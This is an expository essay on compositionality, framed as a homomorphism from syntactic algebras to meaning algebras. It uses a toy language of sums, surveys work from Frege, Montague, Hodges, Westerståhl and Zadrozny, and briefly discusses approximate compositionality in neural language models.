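# Compositionality as exact and approximate homomorphism from syntax to meaning

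## What does it mean for a mapping to preserve composition?

A language is compositional when the meanings of an expression's parts and the way the parts combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine into the meaning of the subject, those of "sleeps" and "quietly" combine into the meaning of the verb phrase, and these two combine into the meaning of the sentence. Philosophers and linguists have argued about this principle for more than a century. Since 1970, many of them have stated it algebraically, as the claim that the map from expressions to meanings is a homomorphism. This means that combining expressions and then mapping the result gives the same meaning as mapping each expression and then combining their meanings. Researchers who study neural networks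 have since borrowed the definition to ask whether the vectors inside a network combine in the same way.

### A small language of sums

Suppose a language has ten words, "zero" to "nine", and one rule, F. The words are its primitives, the expressions that have no parts. F takes any two expressions and puts "plus" between them, so F("two", "three") is "two plus three". F also accepts its own output, so "two plus three" can combine with "four", and there is no longest expression.

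The string "two plus three plus four" can be built by joining "two plus three" to "four" or by joining "two" to "three plus four". A derivation tree records how a string was built, rule by rule, from the primitives. Both trees for this string give nine, but with a second rule for "times", the choice of tree can change the result, so that "two plus three times four" is 20 on one tree and 14 on the other. English has similar ambiguities. Westerståhl (2012), in *Compositionality*, gives the example "old men and women were rescued first", where the women are old on one reading but need not be on the other. For this reason, Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, assign meanings first to derivation trees, and a string has a meaning only relative to a way of building it.

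The grammar also determines what the parts of an expression are. "Mary does not cry" has two parts under some rules ("Mary" and "does not cry") and three under others, which is why Janssen calls "part" a technical notion in *Compositionality*.

Now for the meanings. The obvious meaning for a sum is its value, so let m be the map that takes "two" to 2 and "two plus three" to 5. This m is the meaning map. The quotation marks matter here, because "two" is a word and 2 is a number, and F works only on words. On the side of the numbers some other operation has to do the corresponding work, and in this case it is ordinary addition. An operation on meanings that answers to a syntactic rule is a composition operator; call this one G. The homomorphism equation is then

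$$m(F(a,b)) = G(m(a), m(b)).$$

The equation means that applying F to a and b and then taking the meaning of the result gives the same thing as taking the meanings of a and b and then applying G to them. It can also be drawn as a square with two routes from the top left corner to the bottom right.

```
("two", "three")  --- F: put "plus" between --->  "two plus three"
        |                                                |
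        |  m, on each word                               |  m
        v                                                v
     (2, 3)       ----------- G: add ---------->         5
```

One can go across and then down, writing out the sum and then evaluating it, or down and then across, evaluating the two words and then adding. Both routes give 5. If the two routes give the same result for every pair of expressions, mathematicians say that the square commutes, and m is a homomorphism for the rule F. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) requires only that some G make the equation true, so G need not be addition or any other familiar operation.

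A second map on the same expressions uses that freedom. It sends each expression to "odd" or "even" according to its value. Its operator has four cases: two evens give even, two odds give even, and an odd and an even give odd in either order. For "two plus three", the operator combines even with odd and gives odd, which matches the value, 5. This map is also a homomorphism, although it discards everything about the numbers except whether they are odd or even. A map can lose a lot of information and still preserve composition, as long as what it keeps about the parts determines what it keeps about the whole.

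The map that sends each sum to the number of digits in its value fails that condition. "Two plus three" combines two one-digit numbers, and its value, 5, has one digit. "Five plus five" also combines two one-digit numbers, but its value, 10, has two. An operator G for this map would have to take the pair (1, 1) to both 1 and 2, which no function can do. Setting G(1, 1) = 1 would give the right answer for 55 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits and the wrong one for the other 45. The digit counts of the parts limit the whole to one or two digits, but the condition requires them to determine its digit count exactly.

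Whether the language of sums is compositional depends on the map, because the expressions and the rule were the same in all three cases and only the map changed. Pagin and Westerståhl make the general point that compositionality is a formal property of an assignment of meanings relative to a syntax, and that one kind of meaning may have it where another lacks it.

When a map fails to preserve composition, a common repair is to put more information into the meanings. To get digit counts, for example, one can let the meaning of a sum be its full value and count the digits at the end. Janssen describes the same repair for the expression x+1 in a programming language. The number it stands for depends on what the computer has stored for x, so if the memory holds 7, the number is 8. If the meaning of x+1 is instead a function from memory states to numbers, it is the same in every state, and the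 meanings of larger expressions can be built from it.

G takes only the meanings of the immediate parts as input. Since "two plus three" and "one plus four" both mean 5, every later step must treat them identically. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a linguistic example. If "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" mean exactly the same, no rule that operates on that shared meaning can depend on which noun was the subject.

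### From adding meanings to Montague

Śabara stated a version of the idea that sentences get their meanings from words in India in the fourth or fifth century. In the twelfth, Peter Abelard stated another, that the understanding of a sentence comes from the understanding of its noun and its verb. By the middle of the fourteenth century John Buridan had a general rule, the additive principle, on which a complex expression signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. Pagin and Westerståhl, who trace this history, think the medieval writers lacked the general concept of a function and so proposed one particular function, summing or collecting.

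They object that "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same parts, so the additive principle gives them the same meaning, yet all dogs are animals and not all animals are dogs. This problem doesn't show up in the language of sums, because 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 are equal and a collection of part-meanings is enough to determine the value. It does show up with "minus", since "five minus three" and "three minus five" have the same parts but the values 2 and −2. The homomorphism equation can handle this case because G may be subtraction, which treats its first and second arguments differently.

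Leibniz tried a more algebraic code, in which simple ideas are prime numbers and compound concepts are their products. In Westerståhl's example, animal is 2, rational is 3, and man, the rational animal, is 6. Products ignore order just as sums do, but we can recover the factors 2 and 3 from 6, whereas a sum of 5 could come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4.

The modern principle begins with the logician Gottlob Frege. In an 1892 essay, he assumed that a sentence has a reference and argued that replacing one word with another that has the same reference "can have no bearing upon the reference of the sentence". For Frege, a name refers to an object and a sentence refers to its truth value. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator, so exchanging them should leave a true sentence true. Digit count fails this substitution test. "Two" and "five" have the same digit count, but replacing "two"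 with "five" in "two plus five" changes the value from a one-digit number to a two-digit number. Frege's principle mentions no operator, but Pagin and Westerståhl show that the substitution version is equivalent to the version with operators as long as the parts of meaningful expressions are themselves meaningful.

In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated both versions, one for reference and one for sense (roughly, the thought or part of a thought that an expression conveys), and named them after Frege. The name is still used, though some scholars think it should not be. In *Did Frege Believe Frege's Principle?*, Pelletier (2001) accepts that Frege held the principle for reference but finds no statement of it for sense, the version most later writers have in mind. Some of these writers point to Frege's treatment of belief reports, in which clauses with the same sense can be exchanged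 after "Copernicus believed that". Pelletier replies that Frege describes the exchange as preserving the truth value of the whole report. Frege did not say that it also preserves the report's sense.

In 1884 Frege told readers to ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that words have their own meanings and that sentences get their meanings from them. Janssen's *Frege, contextuality and compositionality* (2001) describes a gradual change in Frege's position, from a strict insistence on context in the 1880s to something close to compositionality from 1914 on. The mathematics does not depend on how the dispute over Frege's views is resolved.

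The principle is older than the word "compositional", which Westerståhl traces to a talk Hilary Putnam gave in Oxford in 1960. Ten years later Richard Montague, a logician who saw no important theoretical difference between English and the artificial languages of logic, made the homomorphism part of the definition of an interpretation.

### Why anyone wants the property

Frege wrote in a 1914 letter that people can understand sentences they have never heard because they construct the sense from parts that correspond to the words. This is the argument from productivity, and it is still the main reason for wanting a language to be compositional. There are 100,000 ways to choose five number words in order and 14 derivation trees that join five words in pairs, which makes 1.4 million expressions with exactly five number words. With six words there are 42 million. Nobody could learn the values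 of all these expressions one at a time, but ten word values and one operation determine them all. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) connects this with Wilhelm von Humboldt's 1836 remark that language makes infinite use of finite means. Here the finite means are a lexicon and a finite set of operations, and the homomorphism extends them to expressions of any depth. The argument holds even without infinitely many sentences, because people can understand far more sentences than they could memorise.

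A second argument starts from systematicity, the fact that people who understand some sentences can generally understand recombinations of them. Someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" will also understand "the dog is awake". We would expect this if the meanings of the parts and the rule for combining them fix the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious about this argument than about the first. It is unclear how far the pattern reaches, for example whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". And a speaker who knows the two original sentences might be drawing on the meanings of those whole sentences as well as the meanings of their words.

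Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, not proofs, and critics such as the philosopher Stephen Schiffer have offered a rival explanation. Perhaps speakers work out the meaning of a new sentence by a procedure that looks at the words themselves as well as their meanings. Such a procedure could handle endless new sentences and still break the homomorphism equation. For example, people can tell that "seven plus eight" has a two-digit answer without having seen that sum before, even though the digit count is not compositional. A defender can answer that people get the digit count from the sum's value, which is compositional, so the example supports the principle at the level of values. That seems right for sums, but whether it is right for English depends on how speakers actually interpret sentences.

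The equation guarantees that the meanings of the parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole, but not that anyone can work that meaning out. Pagin and Westerståhl note that the definition does not require the operators to be computable. An explanation of how people understand new sentences needs operators that a finite mind can carry out, and compositionality alone does not guarantee them.

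### Vectors in the place of meanings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists large language models as a recent challenge to both arguments. These models process sentences that were not in their training data, using vectors (long lists of numbers) that they compute for words and strings of words. If they do this without anything like an internal compositional semantics, then the ability to process new sentences is weaker evidence for compositionality than it seemed.

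To find out, one can replace the meanings in the equation with vectors, since m(a) need not be a number, a truth value or a thought. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) takes the meanings to be patterns of activation in a brain or a network, and treats compositionality as a matter of degree. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) train small language models on commands such as "jump twice". They ask how well an operator for "twice" can produce the vector for "jump twice" from the vector for "jump". This puts vectors in the bottom corners of the square above.

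With vectors, however, the two routes rarely produce exactly the same result, because training seldom makes two long lists of numbers match in every place. Codes made of letters can also be inexact. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) describes a network's code for coloured shapes in which "xx" mostly goes with blue and "aa" with square. The code has some structure, but no assignment of letters to colours and shapes reproduces every message. An and Du therefore write their version of the equation with ≈ instead of =.

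## How is the exact definition stated?

The equation that An and Du relax concerns a single rule, such as putting "plus" between two sums. Most languages have many rules, and the full definition imposes the equation on all of them. It starts from a syntactic algebra, which is a set of expressions together with the rules that build larger expressions from smaller ones, and a meaning map m. The map is compositional if for every rule F there is an operation G_F on meanings such that

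$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k)) = G_F(m(e_1),\ldots,m(e_k))$$

whenever F(e₁, …, eₖ) has a meaning. The number k is how many expressions the rule combines, which is two for "plus" and one for a rule that puts "not" in front of a sentence. The meanings and the operations G_F together make up the semantic algebra, and m is a homomorphism from the syntactic algebra to the semantic one.

G_F can differ from rule to rule, but each rule must have the same G_F for all expressions. Two rules may also share an operation, as Janssen points out. If the language of sums had a second rule that forms "the sum of two and three", addition could be the operation for both.

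### Rules that do not apply to everything

Pagin and Westerståhl illustrate the syntax with "most dogs bark". One rule, N, combines "most" and "dog" into the noun phrase "most dogs", and another, S, combines that phrase with "bark" into a sentence. "Dog" can stand for the set of dogs, and "bark" for the set of things that bark. "Most" can stand for a relation between two sets, which holds when more members of the first set are inside the second than outside it. The operation for N puts the set of dogs into the first place of this relation. This gives a condition that a set meets if it contains more dogs than it leaves out. The operation for S applies this condition to the set of barkers. If there are three dogs and two bark, the set of barkers meets the condition and the sentence is true.

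S cannot combine "most dogs" with "dog", so the definition must prevent rules from applying to the wrong inputs. In 1970 Montague did this with sorts. In a many-sorted algebra every expression belongs to a sort, such as noun phrase or verb, and each rule specifies the sorts of its inputs and its output. Meanings have sorts too, and the homomorphism must map each expression to a meaning of the corresponding sort. In 2001 the logician Wilfrid Hodges used a simpler device, the partial algebra, in which a rule is a function that may have no output for some inputs, as S has none for "most dogs" and "dog". Hodges also assumed no structure among the meanings. They form a set, with operations added only when the equation requires them.

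Westerståhl, in *On the Compositional Extension Problem* (2004), compares many-sorted algebras with partial ones. Any many-sorted algebra becomes a partial one if each rule is undefined outside its sorts. The reverse conversion can fail, because a rule defined by sorts must accept every pairing of something from its first sort with something from its second. Westerståhl borrows an example from the linguists Edward Keenan and Edward Stabler, in which a rule attaches case endings to noun phrases. Most noun phrases take the nominative ending, but a reflexive pronoun does not. A partial rule can be undefined for just that pair, whereas a many-sorted grammar has to divide its sorts or its rules to exclude it.

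### Why trees have the meanings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "big dogs and cats" as a phrase with two derivations. Suppose an animal shelter has three big dogs, two small dogs, one big cat and four small cats. If "big" applies to "dogs and cats", the phrase refers to four animals. If "big" applies only to "dogs", the phrase refers to eight, the three big dogs and all five cats. A function gives one output for each input, so no function from strings to sets of animals can assign both sets to this phrase.

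The derivation trees are different, however. With the rules written as symbols, one is Big(And(dogs, cats)) and the other is And(Big(dogs), cats). Logicians call such formulas terms. The terms of a language form the term algebra, in which applying a rule to some trees produces the larger tree. One map from this algebra spells each tree as a string, and it sends both of these trees to "big dogs and cats". A second map, the meaning map, sends them to different sets. This also handles ambiguous words, since a grammar can have two primitives, bank₁ and bank₂, with the same spelling.

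The parts of an expression are then the parts of its tree, not of its string. In *Compositionality*, Westerståhl uses a grammar in which "he" is a part of "Mary likes him", because a rule turns "he" into "him", even though the string "he" does not occur in the sentence. A string of words can also occur in a sentence without being a part of it. The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that "Plato was bald" occurs inside "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". If we replace it with "baldness was an attribute of Plato", which means roughly the same, we get nonsense. This is no objection to compositionality, because no rule of English builds the long sentence out of the short one.

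Some linguists, including Pauline Jacobson, prefer to assign meanings directly to surface strings and let one string have several meanings. They object to the hidden structure that other theories place between a string and its meaning. This choice affects the form of the grammar but doesn't change the equation.

### Operators and substitution

Frege's substitution test needs only sameness of meaning. Two trees t and u are synonymous, written t ≡ u, if both have meanings and the meanings are equal. In the substitution version of compositionality, replacing parts of a tree with synonyms produces a tree synonymous with the original, provided both trees have meanings. The proof that this is equivalent to the version with operators relies on the domain principle, the assumption that every part of a meaningful tree is meaningful.

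To get from operators to substitution, begin with immediate parts. If t₁ ≡ u₁ and t₂ ≡ u₂, then

$$m(F(t_1,t_2)) = G_F(m(t_1),m(t_2)) = G_F(m(u_1),m(u_2)) = m(F(u_1,u_2)),$$

because the middle step only exchanges equal inputs. For replacements deeper in the tree, work upwards from the places where they occur. At each node, the old and new versions of the immediate parts have meanings, by the domain principle, and those meanings are equal, by the previous step. The equation above then makes the old and new versions of the node synonymous, and so on up to the top.

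For the other direction, we assume the substitution version and construct an operator G_F. If there are trees t and u with meanings x and y for which F(t, u) has a meaning, G_F(x, y) is that meaning. Otherwise, G_F(x, y) is undefined. This definition requires every such choice of trees to give the same value. If t′ and u′ are another such choice, then t′ ≡ t and u′ ≡ u, so F(t′, u′) ≡ F(t, u) by the substitution version. G_F is therefore well defined, and it satisfies the equation by construction.

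The construction depends only on which trees share a meaning. An equivalence relation is a congruence if replacing parts of a tree with equivalent parts always gives an equivalent tree. For a compositional map, sameness of meaning is a congruence, so we could discard the meanings and work with classes of synonyms. In the language of sums, one class contains "five", "two plus three" and "one plus four", and another contains "four" and "two plus two". To add the two classes, we take any member of each, put "plus" between them, and find the class of the result, which is always the class of "nine". With digit counts, the result would depend on which members we took, because digit counts fail the substitution test.

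Without the domain principle, checking one step at a time can miss a failure. Suppose a theory gives meanings to words and whole sentences but not to the phrases between them. Replacing a word with a synonym could then change a sentence's meaning without any single step violating the condition on immediate parts, because the intermediate phrases have no meanings to compare. The general substitution version detects the failure because it compares the sentences directly.

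The equivalence also shows what a counterexample requires. According to Westerståhl's *Questions about Compositionality*, showing that adjective-noun combinations are not compositional would take, for instance, a second adjective that applies to exactly the same things as "white" but gives a different result when combined with "wine". Westerståhl knew of no one who had suggested such a case. People have argued that these combinations are not compositional because white wine is not the overlap of white things and wine, but Westerståhl replies that this shows only that the operator combining the two meanings is not always intersection.

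### What the primitives fix

On a term algebra, the operators and the meanings of the primitives determine the whole map. Suppose m and m′ agree on every primitive and satisfy the equation with the same operators. If they agree on the parts of a tree, they agree on the tree, because both apply the same operator to the same meanings. Every tree is built from primitives in finitely many steps, so they agree everywhere.

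Such a map also exists for any choice of primitive meanings, provided the operators are defined for the inputs they receive. One computes the meaning of a tree from the bottom up. Each tree gets only one meaning because it has only one top rule and one list of immediate parts, whereas a string can have more than one, as "two plus three times four" had 20 and 14. Montague used this fact to define an interpretation as the unique homomorphism generated by a choice of meanings for the primitives.

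The same rules can therefore support very different maps. If every number word means 1 and the operator is addition, the meaning of a sum is the count of its number words, so "two plus three plus four" means 3. If every number word means 0 and the operator adds one to the larger of its two inputs, the meaning is the height of the derivation tree.

The map does not fully determine the operators. If it sends each sum to its value, G must behave like addition on 0, 1, 2 and so on. But no sum in the language means −1 or ½, so G could return anything for those inputs, or be undefined on them, and the equation would still hold.

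### Looking below the immediate parts

So far the operator has taken only the meanings of the immediate parts as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this local compositionality and contrasts it with a weaker, global version, in which the meaning of a whole may depend on its entire derivation tree and the meanings of all its constituents. If "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" mean the same, local compositionality requires "book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" to mean the same too. Global compositionality allows the two sentences to differ in meaning, because "book thieves" has internal structure and "biblioklepts" is a single word.

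The language of sums can illustrate the difference between local and global compositionality. Suppose each of the ten words means its number, but every longer sum means only its digit count. "Two plus three" and "zero plus three" then have the same meaning, one digit. Adding "five" to each gives 10 and 8, which have different digit counts, so the map is not locally compositional. It is still globally compositional, because the tree and the ten word meanings determine every digit count.

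Pagin and Westerståhl object that the global version is of little use to speakers. Each of the 14 tree shapes for a sum of five words may need its own operation from the five word meanings to the meaning of the whole. The number of shapes grows without limit as sums get longer, and there is no guarantee that speakers can work out the operation for a large shape from those for smaller ones. Possessives such as "some student's" may be an intermediate case, where the operation has to look two levels down to use the meanings of "some" and "student" separately.

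A recursive semantics relaxes the definition in another way. It computes the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its immediate parts, but the operation may also inspect the parts themselves:

$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k)) = R_F(m(e_1),\ldots,m(e_k),e_1,\ldots,e_k).$$

Quotation is the clearest case. "'Cicero' has six letters" is true and "'Tully' has six letters" is false, although both names refer to the same man. An operation that takes the quoted word itself as input can easily give the right truth values, but swapping the names changes the truth value, so the semantics is not compositional for reference. Critics such as Schiffer offer procedures of this kind as a rival to compositionality. Compositionality does not guarantee a recursive semantics either, because only a recursive semantics has to use computable operations.

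### When only some expressions have meanings

A linguist who has worked out meanings for part of a language will want to know whether they can extend the account to the rest. Hodges posed this as the extension problem. Given a compositional map that assigns meanings to only some expressions, is there a compositional map on the whole language that agrees with it?

Westerståhl gives an example in which the meanings satisfy the substitution version but cannot be extended to every expression without violating it. Take primitives a, b and c and two rules, P and Q, that each apply to one expression. Suppose that a and b are synonyms, that P(b) is synonymous with c, that Q(P(a)) and Q(c) have different meanings, and that P(a) and Q(P(b)) have no meanings yet. If P(a) is then given a meaning, it must be the meaning of P(b), since a and b are synonyms, and therefore also the meaning of c. Q(P(a))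 and Q(c) would then have to be synonymous, which contradicts the assumption that their meanings differ.

Hodges found two conditions that rule out such cases. One is that every expression occurs in some meaningful expression, as every word of a language occurs in some sentence. The other, the Husserl property, is that replacing an expression with a synonym never makes a meaningful whole meaningless. English may lack this property. "Likely" and "probable" mean nearly the same, but "Jacques is likely to leave" is fine while "Jacques is probable to leave" arguably isn't.

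Under these two conditions, a compositional map has exactly one extension, up to the choice of labels for meanings, in which an expression's meaning is its contribution to the expressions that already had meanings. Two expressions make the same contribution if replacing one with the other in a larger expression never changes whether the larger expression has one of the original meanings, or which one it has. Hodges proved that this extension is compositional. He called it Fregean after Frege's context principle, the 1884 rule that one should look to whole sentences for what a word means.

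For example, suppose we add "equals" to the language of sums and know only which equations are true. The sums themselves have no meanings yet. Replacing "two plus three" with "five" never changes whether an equation is true, but replacing "two" with "three" can, because "two equals two" is true and "three equals two" is false. Two sums make the same contribution exactly when they have the same value, so the Fregean extension recovers the numbers from the truth values of the equations. On this reading, Frege's context principle is compatible with words having their own meanings.

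Westerståhl's own theorem covers a different situation, in which the linguist has a fragment of the language and every part of a meaningful expression is already meaningful. A compositional extension to the whole language then always exists, even without the Husserl property. The proof first assigns meanings to the expressions that differ from meaningful ones only by an exchange of synonyms, using the meanings that compositionality requires. This can create new synonyms, so the step must be repeated, possibly infinitely often. All remaining expressions then receive the same new meaning.

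That last step satisfies the definition, but it would be a poor account of the leftover expressions. Many different extensions of this kind are possible, so a learner who knows a fragment can infer rather little about the rest from compositionality alone. Westerståhl left open the case in which every expression occurs in a meaningful expression but the Husserl property fails.

### First-order logic

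First-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", has a semantics due to Alfred Tarski that needs some care to fit the definition. A formula such as "x is even" is true or false only relative to an assignment, which gives each variable a value. Suppose the variables range over 1, 2 and 3, and the assignment gives x the value 2. Then "x is even" and "x = x" are both true, but "for every x, x is even" is false and "for every x, x = x" is true. An operator on truth values for "for every x" would therefore have to send true to both false and true.

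Janssen describes the standard remedy, in which the meaning of a formula is the set of all assignments that make it true. "And" then corresponds to the intersection of two sets, and "not" to the complement. With two variables, each assignment is a point in a grid, and the operator for "for some x" adds every point that differs from a point in the set only in its value for x.

```
          x < y               for some x, x < y

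y = 3     ●  ●  ·                 ●  ●  ●
y = 2     ●  ·  ·                 ●  ●  ●
y = 1     ·  ·  ·                 ·  ·  ·
      x = 1  2  3             x = 1  2  3
```

The left side shows the three assignments that make "x < y" true. The operator for "for some x" fills any row that already contains a point, which leaves the six assignments where y is 2 or 3. This is correct because the range contains a number smaller than 2 and a number smaller than 3, but none smaller than 1. The operator for "for every x" keeps only the rows that are already full, and here there are none. Both operators use only the set for the smaller formula, so the equation holds. As in Janssen's treatment of x+1, the repair takes what the meaning varied with, here the assignment, and makes it part of the meaning.

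Trueman (2025), in *Determinate Compositionality*, is not satisfied with this repair. Trueman starts with the usual semantics, which gives each expression a value relative to one assignment, and shows that it fails the substitution version of compositionality. Let a be a name for Ann, and let the assignment also give x the value Ann. Then "a admires x" and "x admires a" have the same truth value, since each is true exactly when Ann admires herself. Putting "for every x" in front gives "Ann admires everyone" and "everyone admires Ann", which can differ in truth value.

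Trueman grants that treating semantic values as functions from variable assignments (in effect, Janssen's sets) would restore compositionality, but objects that this adds those functions to the world a theory describes. A theory of celestial mechanics should be about stars and planets, but on this semantics its terms would stand for functions from variable assignments to stars and planets.

Bryan Pickel and Brian Rabern showed in 2022 that the problem also arises in Frege's syntax, in which variables have no values and a predicate is a sentence with a name deleted. If a and b both name Ann, then "a admires b" and "b admires a" have the same truth value. Deleting b from them gives "a admires __" and "__ admires a", which can apply to different people even though the deletion rule's inputs had the same values.

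Trueman changes the definition. We can get "a admires __" by deleting b from "a admires b" or by deleting c from "a admires c", so the expression has more than one history. These histories differ in the deleted name but share "admires" and a. Trueman counts something as a constituent only if it appears at the same place in every history of the expression, and requires substitution to preserve values only for constituents. The deleted name is not a constituent in this sense, so the example is no longer a problem, and Trueman proves that the Fregean semantics meets the revised condition. The revision changes nothing for the standard syntax with variables, which gives each formula only one history. To benefit from it, a follower of Tarski would also have to change the syntax, for instance by replacing bound variables with lines that connect a quantifier to its gaps.

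The two repairs have different drawbacks. Sets of assignments make meanings more complicated but keep the original equation, with operators that use only immediate parts. Trueman keeps the simple values but loses this locality, since evaluating a predicate like "a admires __" requires following at least one branch of its history down to the primitives. The complaint about celestial mechanics matters to someone who reads a theory's commitments off the meanings of its terms, but it is not an objection to the algebra, where meanings can be any set at all.

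### Adding a context

Assignments are one example of something more general. The truth of "I am hungry" depends on who is speaking and when, and one can handle this by giving the meaning map a second argument, so that m(e, c) is the meaning of e in context c. The natural version of the equation keeps the context fixed throughout:

$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k),c) = G_F(m(e_1,c),\ldots,m(e_k,c)).$$

Pagin and Westerståhl point to "it rains" as a possible failure. The truth of the sentence depends on the place, but arguably neither "it" nor "rains" changes its meaning from place to place. Two contexts would then supply the same part meanings and different truth values. A weaker version allows for this by giving the context to the operator as an extra input:

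$$m(F(e_1,\ldots,e_k),c) = G_F(m(e_1,c),\ldots,m(e_k,c),c).$$

Alternatively, one can build the context into the meaning. An expression's standing meaning is the function that takes each context to the expression's meaning in that context. Standing meaning depends only on the expression, so the original definition applies to it. If either of the equations with contexts holds, standing meanings are compositional.

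The converse fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the linguist Philippe Schlenker of how it might. On 4 January 2000, "he left two days ago" and "he left on 2 January 2000" have the same meaning in context. But they contribute differently after "Over the years, John told me that", even if someone utters both longer sentences that day. With "two days ago", John seems to have reported a different departure each time. So exchanging sentences with the same meaning in context can change the meaning of the whole. Standing meanings may still be compositional, because the two short sentences differ in standing meaning: on any other day they would describe different departures. Quantifiers behave similarly if we treat assignments as contexts. The truth values of "x is even" at all assignments are enough to evaluate "for every x, x is even", but its truth value at one assignment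 is not, even if the operator also receives that assignment.

An expression's meaning can also depend on the surrounding words, as in quotation. To handle this, Pagin and Westerståhl describe a generalisation with several meaning maps, in which the syntactic rule and the current map together determine which map applies to each part. Outside quotation marks, one map sends both "Cicero" and "Tully" to the man. Inside them, a second map sends each word to itself. The two names are synonyms under the first map but not the second, so "'Cicero' has six letters" and "'Tully' has six letters" can differ in truth value without violating the generalised definition.

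## Does the exact definition rule anything out?

The homomorphism equation requires an operator for each syntactic rule but does not restrict what that operator can be. Two kinds of meaning map therefore satisfy it automatically. If every expression has the same meaning, each operator can return that meaning for every input. If no two expressions have the same meaning, each operator can be a lookup table from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole.

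To prove the second claim, take a map m that gives every expression its own meaning, and a rule F that combines two expressions. When the operator G receives the meanings x and y, at most one expression has the meaning x and at most one has the meaning y. G can recover those two expressions, apply F to them and return the meaning of the result:

$$G(x,y) = m(F(m^{-1}(x),\,m^{-1}(y))).$$

If no expressions a and b have the meanings x and y, or if F does not combine them into something meaningful, G(x, y) is undefined. Setting x = m(a) and y = m(b) gives G(m(a), m(b)) = m(F(a, b)), which is the homomorphism equation. The substitution version leads to the same conclusion more directly, because an expression with no synonyms cannot fail a test that replaces it with a synonym.

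Suppose someone gives each expression in the language of sums a different random number. The table for "plus" might begin like this.

| Expression | Meaning of first part | Meaning of second part | Meaning of whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two plus three" | 71 | 8 | 5,306 |
| "three plus two" | 8 | 71 | 40 |
| "two plus two" | 71 | 71 | 913 |

The first million rows would not help predict the next one. This map is still a homomorphism, in exactly the same sense as the map from each sum to its value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* has a similar example in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" that the cat dances and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats, so sentences that share a word need not share any meaning.

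All the constraints come from synonyms. In a language with only the ten number words and the 100 sums of two words, we can give the sums any meanings we like if the ten words have ten different meanings. If we add "deuce" as a synonym of "two", there are 121 sums, and 21 of them contain "deuce". Each of these must mean the same as the sum with "two" in its place, but the other 100 are as free as before. If "deuce plus five" differed in meaning from "two plus five", speakers could make the language compositional just by dropping "deuce".

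### Encoding any meaning in a compositional one

Some maps do fail the test, as digit count did. In 1994, however, Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that for any meaning map m, compositional or not, there is another map μ that is a homomorphism and from which we can recover m. If s.t is the expression that joins s and t, then

$$\mu(s.t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu(s)(s) = m(s).$$

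The new meaning μ(s) is a function that maps the new meaning of t to the new meaning of the combination of s and t, and maps the expression s itself to the old meaning of s.

One of Zadrozny's examples has the five expressions "wall", "seas", "high", "high wall" and "high seas", where "high seas" is an idiom for the open sea. If we add "oceans" as a synonym of "seas" and take "high oceans" literally, as tall seas, compositionality fails, because "seas" and "oceans" have the same meaning but "high seas" and "high oceans" do not. Zadrozny's method replaces each meaning with a table. Capitals stand for the original meanings.

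```
μ(wall)        = { wall → WALL }
μ(seas)        = { seas → SEA }
μ(oceans)      = { oceans → SEA }
μ(high)        = { high → HIGH,
                   μ(wall)   → μ(high wall),
                   μ(seas)   → μ(high seas),
                   μ(oceans) → μ(high oceans) }
μ(high wall)   = { high wall → TALL WALL }
μ(high seas)   = { high seas → OPEN SEA }
μ(high oceans) = { high oceans → TALL SEA }
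```

To interpret "high seas", we look up μ(seas) in the table for "high" and get μ(high seas), which is also a table. Looking up "high seas" in this second table gives OPEN SEA. The same steps give TALL SEA for "high oceans". The results can differ because μ(seas) and μ(oceans) are different tables, and those tables differ only because one contains the word "seas" and the other the word "oceans".

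In a larger language the tables can be circular. If any two expressions can combine, "two" can combine with itself, so the table for "two" has to list itself among its own inputs. Standard set theory does not allow this. Zadrozny therefore uses Peter Aczel's set theory, which allows it and is consistent if the standard theory is. In Aczel's theory, the equations for all the tables together have exactly one solution. Zadrozny notes the bizarre consequence that one could start from letters instead of words and make the meaning of every sentence a function of the meanings of its letters.

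Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, replies that the result can be proved without this machinery. Let the new meaning of an expression a be the pair ⟨a, m(a)⟩. No two expressions have the same pair, so the new map is compositional by the lookup-table argument, and the old meaning is the second member of the pair. Unlike the pairs, Zadrozny's tables make function application the only operation, but the definition of compositionality doesn't require that.

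Two older results are similar. Johan van Benthem argued from the fact that any choice of word meanings and operators extends to a homomorphism, which Montague also used to define interpretations. Westerståhl objects that van Benthem assumes we have no prior views about what complex expressions mean. Theo Janssen proved that if a computer program can list the strings of a language, then for any assignment of meanings to those strings, there is a grammar that makes the assignment compositional. According to Szabó (2008), Janssen replaces the syntactic operations, while Zadrozny replaces the meanings.

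Changing the syntax can make digit count a homomorphism. The value of a sum has either as many digits as the longer of the two values being added, or one more. So we can split the rule for "plus" into two rules that produce the same strings, one for sums that gain a digit and one for sums that don't. The operator for the first rule returns the larger of the two digit counts plus one, and the operator for the second returns the larger count. But knowing which rule applies requires working out the sum first, so the arithmetic is now part of the grammar instead of the meanings.

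### Synonyms that the encoding separates

Kazmi and Pelletier objected in 1998 that Zadrozny's μ does not assign meanings. They added that the identity map, which sends each expression to itself, would work just as well, because it is compositional and applying m to its output gives the original meanings. Pelletier's *Semantic Compositionality* describes μ as at most a theory of "pointers to meanings".

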